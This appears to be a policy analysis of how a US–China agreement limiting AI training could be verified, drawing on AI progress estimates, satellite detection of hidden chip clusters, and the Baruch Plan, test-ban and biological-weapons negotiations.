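Computing power also affects how much a follower gains from new methods. Cunningham and colleagues cite research suggesting that improved methods divide the computing needed by 2.5 each year for the largest training runs, but by only 1.5 for small ones. After two years, the leader would need about a sixth as much computing for the same result, and a competitor working at small scale about half as much, even if both had read the same papers. Cheap models can still do a lot, though. In AISI's attack simulation, a full run cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, although V4-Pro did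 not get as far.

### Does AI speed up AI research?

The laboratories' own measurements show that AI is doing a fast-growing share of their work. Anthropic rates its research on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that the company's Claude models "led" 26 percent of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. Claude leads when it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic found no area of research in which Claude worked without people.

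OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimates that agents completed 46 percent of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own in October, up from 23 percent in March. Their success rate on four-to-eight-hour tasks rose from 13 to 35 percent. Success rates varied by type of work, from 79 percent for monitoring training runs to 25 percent for writing the code that runs finished models.

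OpenAI acknowledged that some of the improvement may come from a change in which tasks researchers hand over to agents, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). OpenAI's researchers still credited people with nearly all the main ideas behind recent models. Some of those who worked on the first stage of training for GPT-6.2 Astra, released the same day as the report, said they had developed ideas in conversation with an agent. One of them had no confidence that people would remain better than agents at coming up with ideas for long.

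These figures measure how much AI takes part in research, but the speed of the research itself has changed much less. iXBT reports that agents' working time per OpenAI researcher rose elevenfold, to 5.7 eight-hour days per calendar day. On OpenAI's version of the Capabilities Index, however, the frontier has advanced by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, only 17 percent faster than Epoch's figure of 14. The comparison is rough because the two figures cover different periods and use different versions of the index.

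One reason for the difference is that the work still done by people limits how fast research can go. If agents did half of all research tasks instantly and people did the other half at their usual speed, research would only double in speed. Experiments also need chips, however quickly agents write the code. *Lossy self-improvement*, an essay in the AI newsletter Interconnects, predicts that such friction will keep progress closer to linear than exponential.

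Cunningham and colleagues try to work out how strong the feedback would have to be for progress to keep accelerating without extra people or chips. They follow one trip round the loop:

- Better methods raise a model's score. On their estimate, doubling the efficiency of training adds about 4.5 points to the Capabilities Index.
- The better model helps with research, so each added point raises research effort by some percentage.
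- More research effort produces better methods. They assume the two grow in proportion, because both have roughly tripled each year.

Progress keeps accelerating if that doubling of efficiency at least doubles research effort, which requires a productivity gain of about 15 percent per index point. To estimate the actual gain, the economists used a survey in which Anthropic's engineers said AI made them four times as productive. The index had risen 16 points since early 2025, when the benefit was close to zero. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point, below the 15 percent threshold. On these numbers, each improvement leads to another a little over half its size, so the total settles at somewhat more than twice the original gain, much like the shrinking lead in the table above.

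The result depends on the survey answer and on when the gains came. The economists think the fourfold figure is probably too high. If the true gain were twofold, the benefit would be about 4 percent per point. But they also think the benefit per point has been rising. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last 8 of the 16 points, the benefit would be 19 percent per point over that stretch, already above the threshold. Two of the economists, writing for METR (2026), a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, call the calculation "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

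If AI progress accelerated, the same lag in months would become a larger and more dangerous gap in capability. At 14 points a year, a four-month lag is a gap of less than 5 points. If progress became three times as fast, it would be a gap of 14 points, or a full year of progress at today's pace. In August 2025, according to Cunningham and colleagues, experts gave a median 20 percent chance that effective computing power, one important input to AI progress, would be growing three times as fast by 2029. Skilled forecasters gave 8 percent. Those forecasts predate most of the improvement in research agents.

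### How long a cheat could stay ahead

The lags give little support to the idea that the first country to build a better model keeps its lead. Each time an American company has pulled ahead, another company has matched its overall performance within months, often at much lower cost. At 5 a month, a lead that short is too small to require inspectors.

A lead gained through a hidden violation would probably last longer. Companies compete continuously, whereas a state that keeps an agreement holds back and starts to catch up only once it learns that its rival has cheated. If the violation goes unnoticed for a year and the complying state then needs six months to catch up, the lead lasts 18 months and causes a loss of 90. The complying state would then need a detection probability of 0.44, still well below the 0.95 it would need for a loss of 1,000.

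Nothing published so far shows that a lead in AI compounds strongly enough to justify the higher figure, but the estimates are too rough to rule that out. A lead also doesn't have to last if the country that holds it can use it once to disarm a rival. Four months might be enough for an attack on another country's nuclear command systems, if such an attack is possible, but comparing benchmark scores can't establish whether it is.

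## Why the two views lead to incompatible standards

Benchmark scores cannot settle whether a short lead in AI could be decisive, so governments would have to negotiate while still disagreeing about it. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that restraint is rational only if each side has "sufficient confidence" that its rival is also constrained. She wants an agreement under which cheating is easy enough to detect, and its consequences serious enough, that each side does better by complying. But a state that sees AI as an industry and a state that expects it to be decisive would disagree about how much confidence is sufficient. They would be far apart, for example, on whether an agreement could tolerate the risk of one hidden cluster.

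### Ten thousand hidden chips

Suppose an agreement caps every training run at 10²⁵ operations, and one state secretly keeps 10,000 H100s or equivalent chips. At 40 percent of peak speed, as before, those chips would complete about 1.3 × 10²⁶ operations in a year, or 13 times the cap. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-4, released in 2023, and that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ to train Grok 4, released in 2025. The hidden chips could match GPT-4's training run in two months but would need four years to match Grok 4's.

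The cheat might not be able to devote the whole year to one run. By the earlier estimate, OpenAI used only a tenth of its research computing in 2024 for final training runs. If the cheat had to run experiments on the hidden cluster in the same proportion, the final run would come to 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations, barely over the cap. A careful cheat would avoid this by running the experiments in declared data centres, where small runs are legal, and saving the hidden chips for the final run.

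Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that the smallest cluster satellites can reliably find is about 10,000 H100s. A cluster that size fits into about 2,000 square metres, and buildings that small rarely have rows of cooling towers. The estimate is based on one study, in which a program that sorted satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones.

A state that wanted to hide the cluster could generate its own electricity, so that no utility would have a record of it. It could also divide the chips between two buildings, each drawing about 5 megawatts and so too small for satellites to detect reliably. Scher and Thiergart warn that several data centres with, say, 5,000 chips each could carry out one large training run together. Koopmanschap and Barten are unsure what such concealment could achieve. They also leave out legal and commercial obstacles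 to inspection, which they say may matter sooner than the technical limits.

Hindustan Times' *China’s AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips* reports that China has built several large clusters at home with smuggled hardware, including Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The smuggling evaded American export controls, not an international agreement. Because journalists have heard about the clusters, they are better evidence that a country cheating on an agreement could obtain the chips than that it could keep the buildings secret.

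### A minor breach or a fatal one

On the economic view, a country that cheated would struggle to profit from its hidden model, because using the model widely would reveal the violation. It could train a smaller, legal model on the hidden model's outputs, but it would gain less that way.

Ten thousand chips are also very few for a national economy. Koopmanschap and Barten count 20.2 million AI chips worldwide, about 2,000 times as many. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that in November 2026 Chinese companies were renting the equivalent of about 1.2 million H100s in clusters suitable for training the most advanced models. The hidden cluster would be less than 1 percent of that.

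Jia Zijian, who founded the Chinese education company Inspired AI, said the latest American chip restrictions had had minimal impact on firms that build AI into their products. He explained that few of these firms train their own models, and those that do "don't need very high-end computing power", according to The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs*. He is only one founder, and he spoke soon after the rules changed, but his account fits the idea that AI creates value mostly through wide use.

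In the earlier example of steady losses, every thousand hidden chips did 1 unit of harm. This cluster would do 10 units, so the expected loss is 2 if the chance of cheating is 0.2. A state that valued the agreement at 10 could accept that loss without inspectors.

On the decisive view, the cheat could benefit without selling the model, by keeping it secret and using it to find flaws in a rival's networks or speed up its own research. A thirteenfold advantage in computing is nearly four doublings. If each doubling adds about 4.5 points to Epoch's Capabilities Index, as economists estimate for training efficiency, the hidden model would be about 16 points ahead of a legal one. Frontier models currently take more than a year to improve that much.

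But xAI has already trained and sold Grok 4, which took four times as much computing as this cluster could deliver in a year, and that did not give the United States a decisive advantage. The hidden cluster would become much more dangerous as methods improved. If the computing needed for a given ability kept falling by two-thirds a year, then three years from now a year of the cluster's computing would achieve as much as 3.4 × 10²⁷ operations do with today's methods, nearly seven times what Grok 4 took. An agreement that slowed research would also slow this improvement. The fear that 10,000 chips could be fatal is therefore easier to justify for the later years of an agreement than for the first.

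### Six points of disagreement

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Neither country has set a standard for verification, so the table shows only what each belief would imply for a state that held it consistently.

| | AI as an industry | AI as decisive |
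|---|---|---|
| What to limit | Harmful uses and releases | Training runs and chips |
| Smallest violation that counts | Tens of thousands of chips | Perhaps fewer than 1,000 |
| Required detection probability | From none to about 0.5 | 0.95 or more |
| Time allowed for detection | About a year | Weeks |
| Access to sites | Declared sites, satellites and records | Any suspicious building, at short notice |
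| Ambiguous evidence | Ask for an explanation | Assume the worst and respond |

A state that wants AI in every factory would rather limit what companies may release than cap training, because a training cap restricts the industry itself. Release limits would do little for a state that fears a rival gaining a decisive advantage, since the model it fears most is one the rival never releases.

The American rule of 16 November on chips in overseas data centres hints at how small a cluster can concern Washington. According to ChinaTalk, suppliers need a licence if a data centre gives Chinese companies access to more than the equivalent of about 760 H100s. Running for a year at the same 40 percent utilisation, 760 H100s would complete about 10²⁵ operations. The hidden cluster is 13 times as large. But officials can require a licence application simply to learn about a cluster, so the rule does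 not show that they would consider a 760-chip cluster a threat to the country.

**Detection and speed.** The two governments might disagree even about how well a given scheme performs, because the probability of detection depends on how long inspectors have. With the one in ten monthly chance used earlier, inspectors would have a 72 percent chance of finding the hidden cluster within a year, more than enough for a state that needs 50 percent. But the cluster passes the cap in its first month, when inspectors have only a 10 percent chance of finding it. A state that needs 95 percent within that month would consider the same scheme almost worthless.

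A state can use satellites without its rival's permission, but other methods need cooperation. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that aircraft have to enter the other state's airspace, and that analysts need a utility's help to study its electricity records. Sensors that detect vibration from cooling equipment have to be near the building, so they can confirm a suspicion but are little use for searching a country. A state that insists on finding smaller clusters has to ask for more access from the state it is inspecting.

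The two views lead states to treat ambiguous evidence differently. Suppose inspectors ask to enter a building and the owner refuses. Baker and colleagues suggest that an agreement could treat refusal to cooperate as a sign of a real violation, as nuclear inspectors do. That would suit a state that fears a decisive loss, but a company with valuable trade secrets also has good reason to keep foreign inspectors out. If a cheat always refused entry and an honest state refused half the time, a refusal would raise the estimated chance of cheating from 20 percent to only 33 percent. In the earlier example, a state with a loss of 20 would accuse its rival only above 33 percent, while a state with a loss of 1,000 would do so above 1 percent.

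The United States made a mistake of this kind over Iraq before the 2003 war. Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction, but it obstructed the inspectors looking for them, and senior American officials took this as evidence that it had something to hide. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that Saddam Hussein was protecting himself. The inspectors wanted to enter his palaces and interview the security office that guarded him, while the United States was helping his opponents try to overthrow him. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams.

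### The price of being inspected

Coe and Vaynman use Iraq as one of their cases to explain why states so seldom agree to limit their weapons. They argue that fear of secret cheating cannot fully explain this, because a state could always dispel that fear by letting inspectors look everywhere. States refuse such inspections because the inspectors would also learn other things, such as where a state's defences are weak.

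They model a state that might arm in secret and a rival that monitors it. An agreement between the two has to meet two requirements. The transparency requirement, as they call it, is that monitoring must be good enough to deter secret arming. The security requirement is that monitoring must not reveal so much that the monitoring state would do better by attacking, or by building up its own forces, than by keeping the agreement. If deterring secret arming takes more monitoring than the security requirement allows, the two states cannot reach an agreement, even though both would gain from having one.

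The floor is higher the faster a state could arm and the more its success would shift the balance of power, so believing that AI is decisive would raise it. But Coe and Vaynman prove that a high floor cannot prevent an agreement if there is no ceiling. If monitoring revealed nothing of military value, two states could agree to monitoring strict enough to deter cheating, even when cheating could yield a decisive new capability. If detection were certain and immediate, a state whose rival cheated would be no worse off than if it had never signed.

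This seriously qualifies the idea that high stakes rule out verification. In the model, they do so only when inspectors might also expose secrets. The proof also assumes that monitoring can be made nearly perfect and never produces a false alarm, and inspectors of AI are unlikely to achieve either.

Several features of AI would make the trade-off between transparency and security severe. Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to be more intrusive when an agreement limits something small, quick to deploy and hard to distinguish from civilian equipment. The same chips can carry out a banned training run or run models for customers. The trade-off is worse if a state keeps other secrets in the same place. A data centre may hold the finished model, the code that produced it and customers' data, all of which a thief could copy.

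Coe and Vaynman think inspections are less risky at sites that civilian companies own, in countries where the press already reports on most public affairs, which would make the trade-off milder there. Most American data centres fit this description better than Chinese ones do.

Baker and colleagues count the theft of sensitive information among the dangers of verification. They study only methods that might keep models, data and code confidential, many of which nobody has built yet.

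### A floor of 0.95 and a ceiling of 0.5

Coe and Vaynman are concerned with military secrets, which do most of their harm when leaked if an agreement breaks down and the two sides fight or race. A leaked trade secret can do harm even while the agreement is working perfectly. If an inspector passed on a company's training methods, its competitors could use them the next day. A state that thinks of AI as an industry might therefore worry little about its rival's hidden cluster but a great deal about its rival's inspectors.

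Beijing is guarding this know-how more closely. On 16 October 2026 the Commerce Ministry proposed 40 additions to its list of technologies that companies may not export or may export only under licence. Most of the proposals concern AI, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), and companies had to start registering exports of the listed technologies at once. Inspectors would still have less to steal from Chinese companies that let anyone download their models than from American companies that keep theirs private.

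A demand for inspections might also look like an attempt to hold China back. Mint's *AI development pace debate grows* reports that the *Global Times* interpreted Amodei's call for a slowdown that way.

Suppose, again using invented numbers, that the cost of being inspected is 10p/(1 − p), where p is the inspections' detection probability.

| Detection probability (p) | Cost to the inspected state |
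|---|---|
| 0.33 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 10 |
| 0.8 | 40 |
| 0.95 | 190 |
| 0.99 | 990 |

Verification becomes much more intrusive as it becomes more thorough. Inspectors can begin with the easiest methods, such as satellite images and sales records, which reveal few secrets. To find the last few hidden computing clusters, they would need to be able to enter almost any building.

If the agreement is worth 10 to the inspected state, that state can accept a detection probability of at most 0.5. Its rival expects a loss of 1,000 from undetected cheating and, by the earlier formula, needs a probability of at least 0.95. No detection probability satisfies both states, even though both are being reasonable and each would like an agreement on its own terms.

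The rival could not solve this by paying the inspected state to admit more inspectors. At a detection probability of 0.95, the inspected state would be 180 worse off than without the agreement, while its rival would only break even and have nothing to pay with. Their combined outcome is best at a probability of about 0.78, where they would still be 59 worse off in total than without the agreement.

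A more valuable agreement could close the gap. If each state valued the agreement at 40 instead of 10, the floor would fall and the ceiling would rise to meet at 0.8, the only standard both states would accept. Lowering the cost of inspection would also help, but if the agreement were still worth only 10, that cost would have to fall to about a nineteenth of the level assumed here before the inspected state would accept 0.95.

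The gap also depends on the limit the states choose. Breaking a cap of 10²⁷ operations within a year would take about 80,000 hidden H100s, which would draw roughly 80 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten think a cluster approaching that size would be difficult to conceal, though not impossible. Inspectors could then have a high chance of detecting a violation with less access. But a state that feared a model trained with 10²⁶ operations would gain little from a cap that allowed its rival to build one openly.

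### Would the state that demands most admit inspectors?

A state that wants to inspect its rival would normally have to admit the rival's inspectors too, and a belief that AI is decisive could make admitting them harder. If the state thinks one hidden cluster could give its rival a decisive advantage, it must suspect that a hidden cluster of its own could do the same for it, which strongly tempts it to cheat. In the earlier deterrence example, a state that stood to gain 100 and faced a penalty of 10 would comply only if inspectors had at least a 91 percent chance of catching it.

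A state that believes AI's stakes are high would also have more to fear from inspectors, because it would regard its best models as its most dangerous secrets. If this made inspection ten times as harmful to it, and the agreement's value to it were still 10, it could accept at most a 0.09 probability that inspectors would detect its own violations, while asking for 0.95 from its rival.

A state that sees AI as an industry might not need to inspect its rival much. With a loss of 20 and a 0.2 chance of cheating, it needs no inspectors. But if it hears the rival's government talk about winning and concludes that the rival is certain to cheat, the required detection probability becomes 0.5, even though the expected harm from each violation is no greater than before. The rival's belief about AI would then have made this state more demanding without changing what this state thinks about AI.

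The United States has previously asked for more inspection than it was willing to accept. It proposed unlimited inspections for the INF Treaty. Coe and Vaynman find that American policymakers then turned against having them on American soil because Soviet inspectors might learn about stealth technology, radar and industrial processes.

Trump's September remark about reciprocal access suggested a similar reluctance. VOA reports that in November he opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" superintelligence, though he was not talking about inspections.

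The US government does not yet ask its own companies for much of the information that inspectors would want. In *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, Lee and Hedlin write that no federal law specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities to the government. They describe Chinese oversight as stronger but divided among several agencies, and expect binding, verifiable agreements to take both countries a long time.

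None of this proves that believing in a decisive advantage makes a state reluctant to admit inspectors. The United States also leads in AI, and a leader has more secrets to lose whatever it believes about the technology. Trump has economic objections to regulation as well. A state that expected AI to be decisive but lagged well behind might welcome mutual inspections, because it would have less to hide and more to learn.

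The belief can also make a state more willing to be inspected. If fear of losing an AI race led a government to value an agreement at 100 instead of 10, the detection probability it needed would fall to 0.5, as in the earlier example. It could also accept being inspected at that level, even if inspection did it ten times as much harm as it did its rival. A government's willingness therefore depends heavily on how it expects the race to end without an agreement. If it thinks it would probably win, it has little reason to admit inspectors.

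## What past arms control shows about stakes and inspection

Three Cold War negotiations offer a rough test of whether beliefs about stakes drive demands for verification. In 1946 American officials thought the atomic bomb was decisive and wanted an international body to own the plants that could make it. From 1958 to 1963 they disagreed about how much a few secret nuclear tests would matter, and asked the Soviet Union to accept between 7 and 20 inspections a year. In 1972 they thought biological weapons had little military use and signed a treaty with no inspections. This pattern fits the idea that higher stakes lead to stricter demands, but each case has other possible explanations.

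### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, the financier Bernard Baruch presented a new United Nations commission with the American plan for controlling them. In his speech, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he called the bomb the "absolute weapon" and said there was no adequate defence against it. He proposed an international authority that would own or manage every dangerous stage of atomic work, starting with raw uranium. It would license and inspect safer activities, such as running small research reactors, and only the authority could do research on atomic explosives.

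Baruch drew on a State Department study whose panel had started by looking for a system of inspections. According to Atomic Archive's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, the panel concluded that inspection could not be the main safeguard while national governments ran their own atomic industries. Uranium mining is one example. If any country may mine uranium for peaceful purposes, inspectors have to find out what it does with the ore, which is very hard, whereas if only the international authority may mine it, anyone else with a uranium mine is breaking the rules. The panel also wanted warning signs to appear early enough for other countries to act, which is close to the test Nitze set four decades later.

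Baruch thought a country that seized one of the authority's plants might make a bomb within 12 months, or much sooner if it had prepared in secret. He therefore wanted swift punishment that no member of the Security Council could veto. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only after the whole system was working.

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied five days later with a much simpler treaty. According to a cable from the Australian Delegation, United Nations (1946), countries would promise not to use, make or keep atomic weapons and would destroy their stocks within three months of signing, and a committee would consider policing and sanctions. OSTI, the US Energy Department's scientific information office, says Gromyko wanted countries to discuss enforcement only after the ban was in place. The United States would have given up its bombs before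 anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building some. In a telegram, *The Ambassador in the Soviet Union (Smith) to the Secretary of State* (1946), the American ambassador called this "thoroughly disingenuous" and said it obscured the basic issue of inspection.

The Soviet Union later moved slightly toward accepting inspection. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* reports that a Soviet scientific adviser warned in October that his country seemed to oppose verification altogether. In November Stalin approved a proposal for permanent international control with special inspection bodies, but within the Security Council system, where the Soviet Union had a veto. In December the UN commission backed Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet veto in the Security Council prevented their adoption.

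The belief that the bomb was decisive helps explain why Washington asked for so much verification, but not why Moscow asked for so little, since Stalin also valued the bomb highly. In August 1945 he had started a crash programme to build one, and Gromyko said decades later that he was certain Stalin would never have given it up. The two governments differed mainly in their positions. The United States already had the bomb and wanted certainty before giving it up, while the Soviet Union had a secret programme to protect and would have gained from an American promise to disarm first.

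Even Americans who agreed on the bomb's importance disagreed about what to demand. OSTI notes that the State Department panel deliberately left out enforcement to avoid suggesting mistrust of the Soviet Union, whereas Baruch insisted on specific penalties. The panel's case for ownership also rested on the technical problem that uranium has both civilian and military uses. If bombs had needed a material with no peaceful use, inspections might have been enough even for a decisive weapon.

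### How many inspections for a test ban?

In 1958 the United States and the Soviet Union, which both had large nuclear arsenals, began talks with Britain on banning nuclear tests. Tests in the atmosphere were fairly easy to detect from a distance, but an underground test could look like a small earthquake on a seismograph, so the United States wanted inspectors to visit the sites of some suspicious tremors. The CIA's *Policing Nuclear Test Ban* reports that experts meeting in 1958 expected perhaps 100 requests for inspections a year, even if they ignored explosions below five kilotons.

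*The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) summarises declassified American records of the negotiations. The table gives the number of inspections each side would accept on Soviet territory per year.

| Date | United States and Britain | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-1959 | No agreed figure; Washington privately discusses 100 | "No large number" |
| Mid-1960 | 20 | 3 |
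| Spring 1961 | 12 to 20 | 3 |
| November 1961 | 12 to 20 | None |
| Late 1962 | 8 to 10 | 2 or 3 |
| Early 1963 | 7 | 2 or 3 |
| July 1963 | Partial ban, no inspections | Partial ban, no inspections |

In December 1962 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, again proposed two or three inspections because he believed that an American negotiator, Arthur Dean, had offered to accept between two and four. Kennedy (1963), in *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing*, replied that Dean had mentioned only eight to ten. Khrushchev wrote back that inspection was generally unnecessary and that he had agreed to a few visits only for the sake of a treaty. In March he told the British ambassador that he "would add not a single one". The Harvard Crimson's *Towards a Test Ban* and O'Neill both give seven as the last American figure, but Burr and Montford report that Kennedy had authorised his negotiator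 to settle for five.

The American figure of 20 came from a plan to inspect a fifth of the unidentified tremors above a certain size, which implies about 100 such tremors a year. If inspectors chose at random and always recognised the site of a nuclear test, a country that held five secret tests in a year would have a 68 percent chance of getting caught at least once with 20 inspections, but only 14 percent with three. These figures are optimistic. Harold Brown, then a scientific adviser at the talks, thought an inspection's chance of success was "very small".

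American officials disagreed about how much a few missed tests would matter. In 1958 a panel under the physicist Hans Bethe concluded that, except at small yields, the Soviet Union could not significantly improve its weapons through secret tests without a great risk of detection. Bethe did not think small weapons were critically important, because the United States already had every type it needed. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, thought a complete ban would probably favour the United States because it was ahead. He said in 1963 that the risk without a treaty was greater than the risk with one. The Joint Chiefs of Staff thought the United States could keep its superiority only through "an energetic test program", and that banning even the smallest tests would invite Soviet cheating.

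The disagreement between McNamara and the Chiefs is some of the best evidence that beliefs about stakes matter. They faced the same closed society with the same seismographs, but the Chiefs thought tests were more valuable and wanted more protection against hidden ones. That belief also made the treaty less attractive to them, because the treaty would stop the United States from testing too. In the earlier formula, the Chiefs had a higher L and a lower B than McNamara, and the records do not show which made them more demanding.

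It is harder to tell how valuable Khrushchev thought a few hidden American tests would be. His remark that inspection was unnecessary suggests that he did not fear them much, or that he expected to learn of them from the American press or his own spies. He plainly valued Soviet tests, since he ended a three-year testing pause in September 1961. That month, a Soviet diplomat told an American that Moscow was partly reacting to the more advanced US weapons programme.

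Much of the fall in the number of inspections the United States requested came from better science. In 1958 US Air Force analysts overestimated how many small earthquakes occurred in the Soviet Union, which made underground tests seem harder to identify than they were. The White House science adviser told President Eisenhower in 1959 that inspectors might have to check about 1,715 tremors a year to have a real chance of identifying small tests. A later research programme, Project VELA, found far fewer tremors that could be mistaken for tests, and by the end of 1962 the American request had fallen to between eight and ten inspections. If VELA had halved the number of suspicious tremors, ten inspections would have covered the same share of them as 20 had before. The United States could therefore have asked for fewer inspections while keeping the same standard of detection and fearing hidden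 tests as much as before.

Some arguments about evasion resemble those about hidden AI clusters. Albert Latter, a RAND scientist, calculated that a country could muffle a nuclear explosion by setting it off in a huge underground cavity, so that a 100-kiloton explosion would look like one of half a kiloton. But hiding even a 10-kiloton test would take a cavity of about a million cubic metres, and officials disagreed about whether anyone would dig one.

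Fear of espionage better explains the Soviet figure. Eisenhower saw inspection partly as a way to get "qualified observers" into the Soviet Union, so Khrushchev had some reason to suspect the Americans' motives. In his memoirs, Khrushchev wrote that inspectors would have discovered that "we were in a relatively weak position". Kennedy offered to accept reasonable security measures while inspectors travelled to a site, but these could not limit what the inspectors might learn once they arrived. This is the conflict between transparency and security that Coe and Vaynman describe.

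The Senate also made it harder for Kennedy to compromise. Conservative senators had demanded an ironclad inspection system since Eisenhower's time, and opposition from the Joint Chiefs could have doomed any treaty. American officials nevertheless said the number of inspections had a purely technical basis. In a briefing paper archived by the advocacy group ICAAD, they rejected a quota based on "a purely political decision". Kennedy's willingness to settle for five inspections looks more like bargaining, since no seismological finding in the records supports that number.

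Britain accepted the need for inspections but demanded less of them than the United States did. Bethe worried in 1958 that the British would "be willing to settle for substantially less" because they thought any controls the Soviets accepted would be a bonus. Neither openness nor seismic data explains the difference, since Britain was also an open society and had access to the same data. British officials compared a weak inspection system with having no inspections, while many Americans held it to the standard of a perfect system.

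In August 1963, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in outer space. They could monitor these tests with their own instruments, so no foreign inspectors had to enter the Soviet Union. Underground tests, which were hard to verify, remained legal. Since nobody needed to hold them secretly, negotiators no longer had to agree on how much harm a secret underground test would do. McNamara had pointed out a year earlier that such a treaty would let the United States keep testing underground without worrying about Soviet cheating.

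The Joint Chiefs approved the 1963 Limited Test Ban Treaty on condition that the government improved its monitoring and preserved its ability to test. The Senate then approved it by 80 votes to 19. Until 1993, the United States kept ships, aircraft, laboratories and staff ready to resume atmospheric testing in case the Soviet Union cheated or withdrew. This cost between $1.6 billion and $3 billion in total. Underground testing became routine, so the treaty did much less to slow the arms race than a complete ban might have.

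Better detection did not end opposition to a complete ban on nuclear tests. Burr and Montford note that by 2003, instruments could detect tests above one kiloton with "high probability". But Senate Republicans had blocked the 1996 treaty banning all tests, and George W. Bush had called it unverifiable. Some opponents may have thought that tests below one kiloton still mattered, while others wanted the United States to remain free to test.

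### A treaty without inspectors

President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons in November 1969. His advisers thought the United States did not need them, since they were slow and unpredictable and nuclear weapons already deterred a biological attack. They also worried that an American programme might show poorer countries how to make cheap weapons of mass destruction. They still thought biological weapons were dangerous, and trials over the Pacific in the 1960s had suggested that germs could infect people across very large areas.

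The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, banned countries from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons. It had no inspectors. A country that suspected cheating could consult the others or complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Biological Weapons Convention is not a clear case of low stakes leading to weak verification, because Nixon had already given up the weapons before the treaty existed. If the Soviet Union cheated, the United States would be little worse off than if it had never signed. It therefore had little reason to insist on inspections, even if a violation could be very dangerous. Moscow would probably have refused inspections anyway, and they would have been difficult to design, because the same equipment can grow microbes for vaccines or for weapons, and a country can rebuild a destroyed stock from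 a small sample.

The Soviet Union greatly expanded its biological weapons programme after signing the Biological Weapons Convention. Much of the work took place at Biopreparat, an organisation that claimed to make civilian medicines, and the programme as a whole employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States suspected a violation, but Western governments learned the full scale of the programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist, defected to Britain in 1989. Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, acknowledged the programme in 1992.

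Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy director, later said that he and many colleagues had believed Nixon's announcement was a trick and that the Americans were still making biological weapons. He changed his mind after visiting former American weapons sites in December 1991. American intelligence may have encouraged the mistake. Raymond Garthoff, a retired US diplomat and historian, argued that double agents had fed Moscow false reports of a secret American programme. The belief also suited Soviet officials whose careers depended on the work, so it is hard to know how much it contributed to the Soviet programme.

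Inspections of American sites might have reassured Moscow, but Washington had treated inspection mainly as a way to catch Soviet violations. It also thought little of the weapons, so it had little reason to pursue inspection even for that purpose. But deterring the Soviet Union depended on what Soviet leaders thought they would gain from the weapons, and they evidently thought the gain justified a huge secret programme.

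The United States did not become more willing to accept inspections after learning this. In July 2001 it rejected a draft agreement that would have added declarations and visits to the convention. American officials took biological weapons more seriously than Nixon's advisers had, but they said these visits would not catch cheats and could expose secrets from defence laboratories and drug companies.

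### Which explanation fits all three cases

Soviet society was closed, which helps explain why the United States wanted inspectors and why Moscow resisted them. But this cannot explain why American demands fell from international ownership in 1946 to no inspections in 1972, because the Soviet Union remained closed throughout. Fear of espionage made inspections unwelcome to the Soviet Union in all three cases, but it also does not explain why the United States was willing to do without them in one.

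Detection technology alone explains demands for inspection little better. Biological weapons were the hardest of the three to find from a distance, so a state that cared only about detection would have demanded the most inspectors for the 1972 biological treaty. Ratification politics partly follow from beliefs about stakes. In 1974 the Senate unanimously approved the biological treaty with no inspections, after years in which some senators had called the proposed test-ban inspections too weak. Senators seem to have minded gaps in verification much less when they thought the United States had little to lose.

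The cases support a limited version of the argument. A state tends to ask for stricter verification when it believes that undetected cheating would leave it much worse off than having no agreement. How much worse off depends partly on the weapon's power and partly on what the state gives up by signing. The state's belief is a poor guide to what a rival will accept or how strongly the rival is tempted to cheat. There are only three cases, and almost all the evidence of changing demands comes from one country.

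### What does not carry over to AI

Nuclear tests had very little civilian use. The US Atomic Energy Commission hoped to dig a new Panama Canal with nuclear explosives, but test-ban negotiators quickly dropped an article that would have allowed peaceful explosions. Negotiators today could not dismiss the civilian uses of AI chips so easily. AI is closer to atomic energy in 1946, when the State Department panel decided that inspectors could not reliably separate peaceful work from military work in national hands. Applying the panel's solution today would mean putting the world's largest data centres under international ownership, which a government that sees AI as its main source of growth would find very hard to accept.

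Governments ran the nuclear weapons programmes, but private companies own most of the chips and models that an AI agreement would limit. Baruch also wanted his authority to lead the world in atomic research so that it could recognise misuse. To lead AI research for the same purpose, an AI authority would have to compete with these companies for researchers and computing power.

AI also changes faster than the weapons in these treaties did. The test-ban talks took nearly five years, during which better seismology reduced the number of inspections the United States thought it needed. At the rate of improvement used earlier, the computing power needed for a given AI ability would fall to about 0.4 percent of its original level in five years. An agreed tolerance for hidden chips could therefore be far too loose by the time countries signed a treaty.

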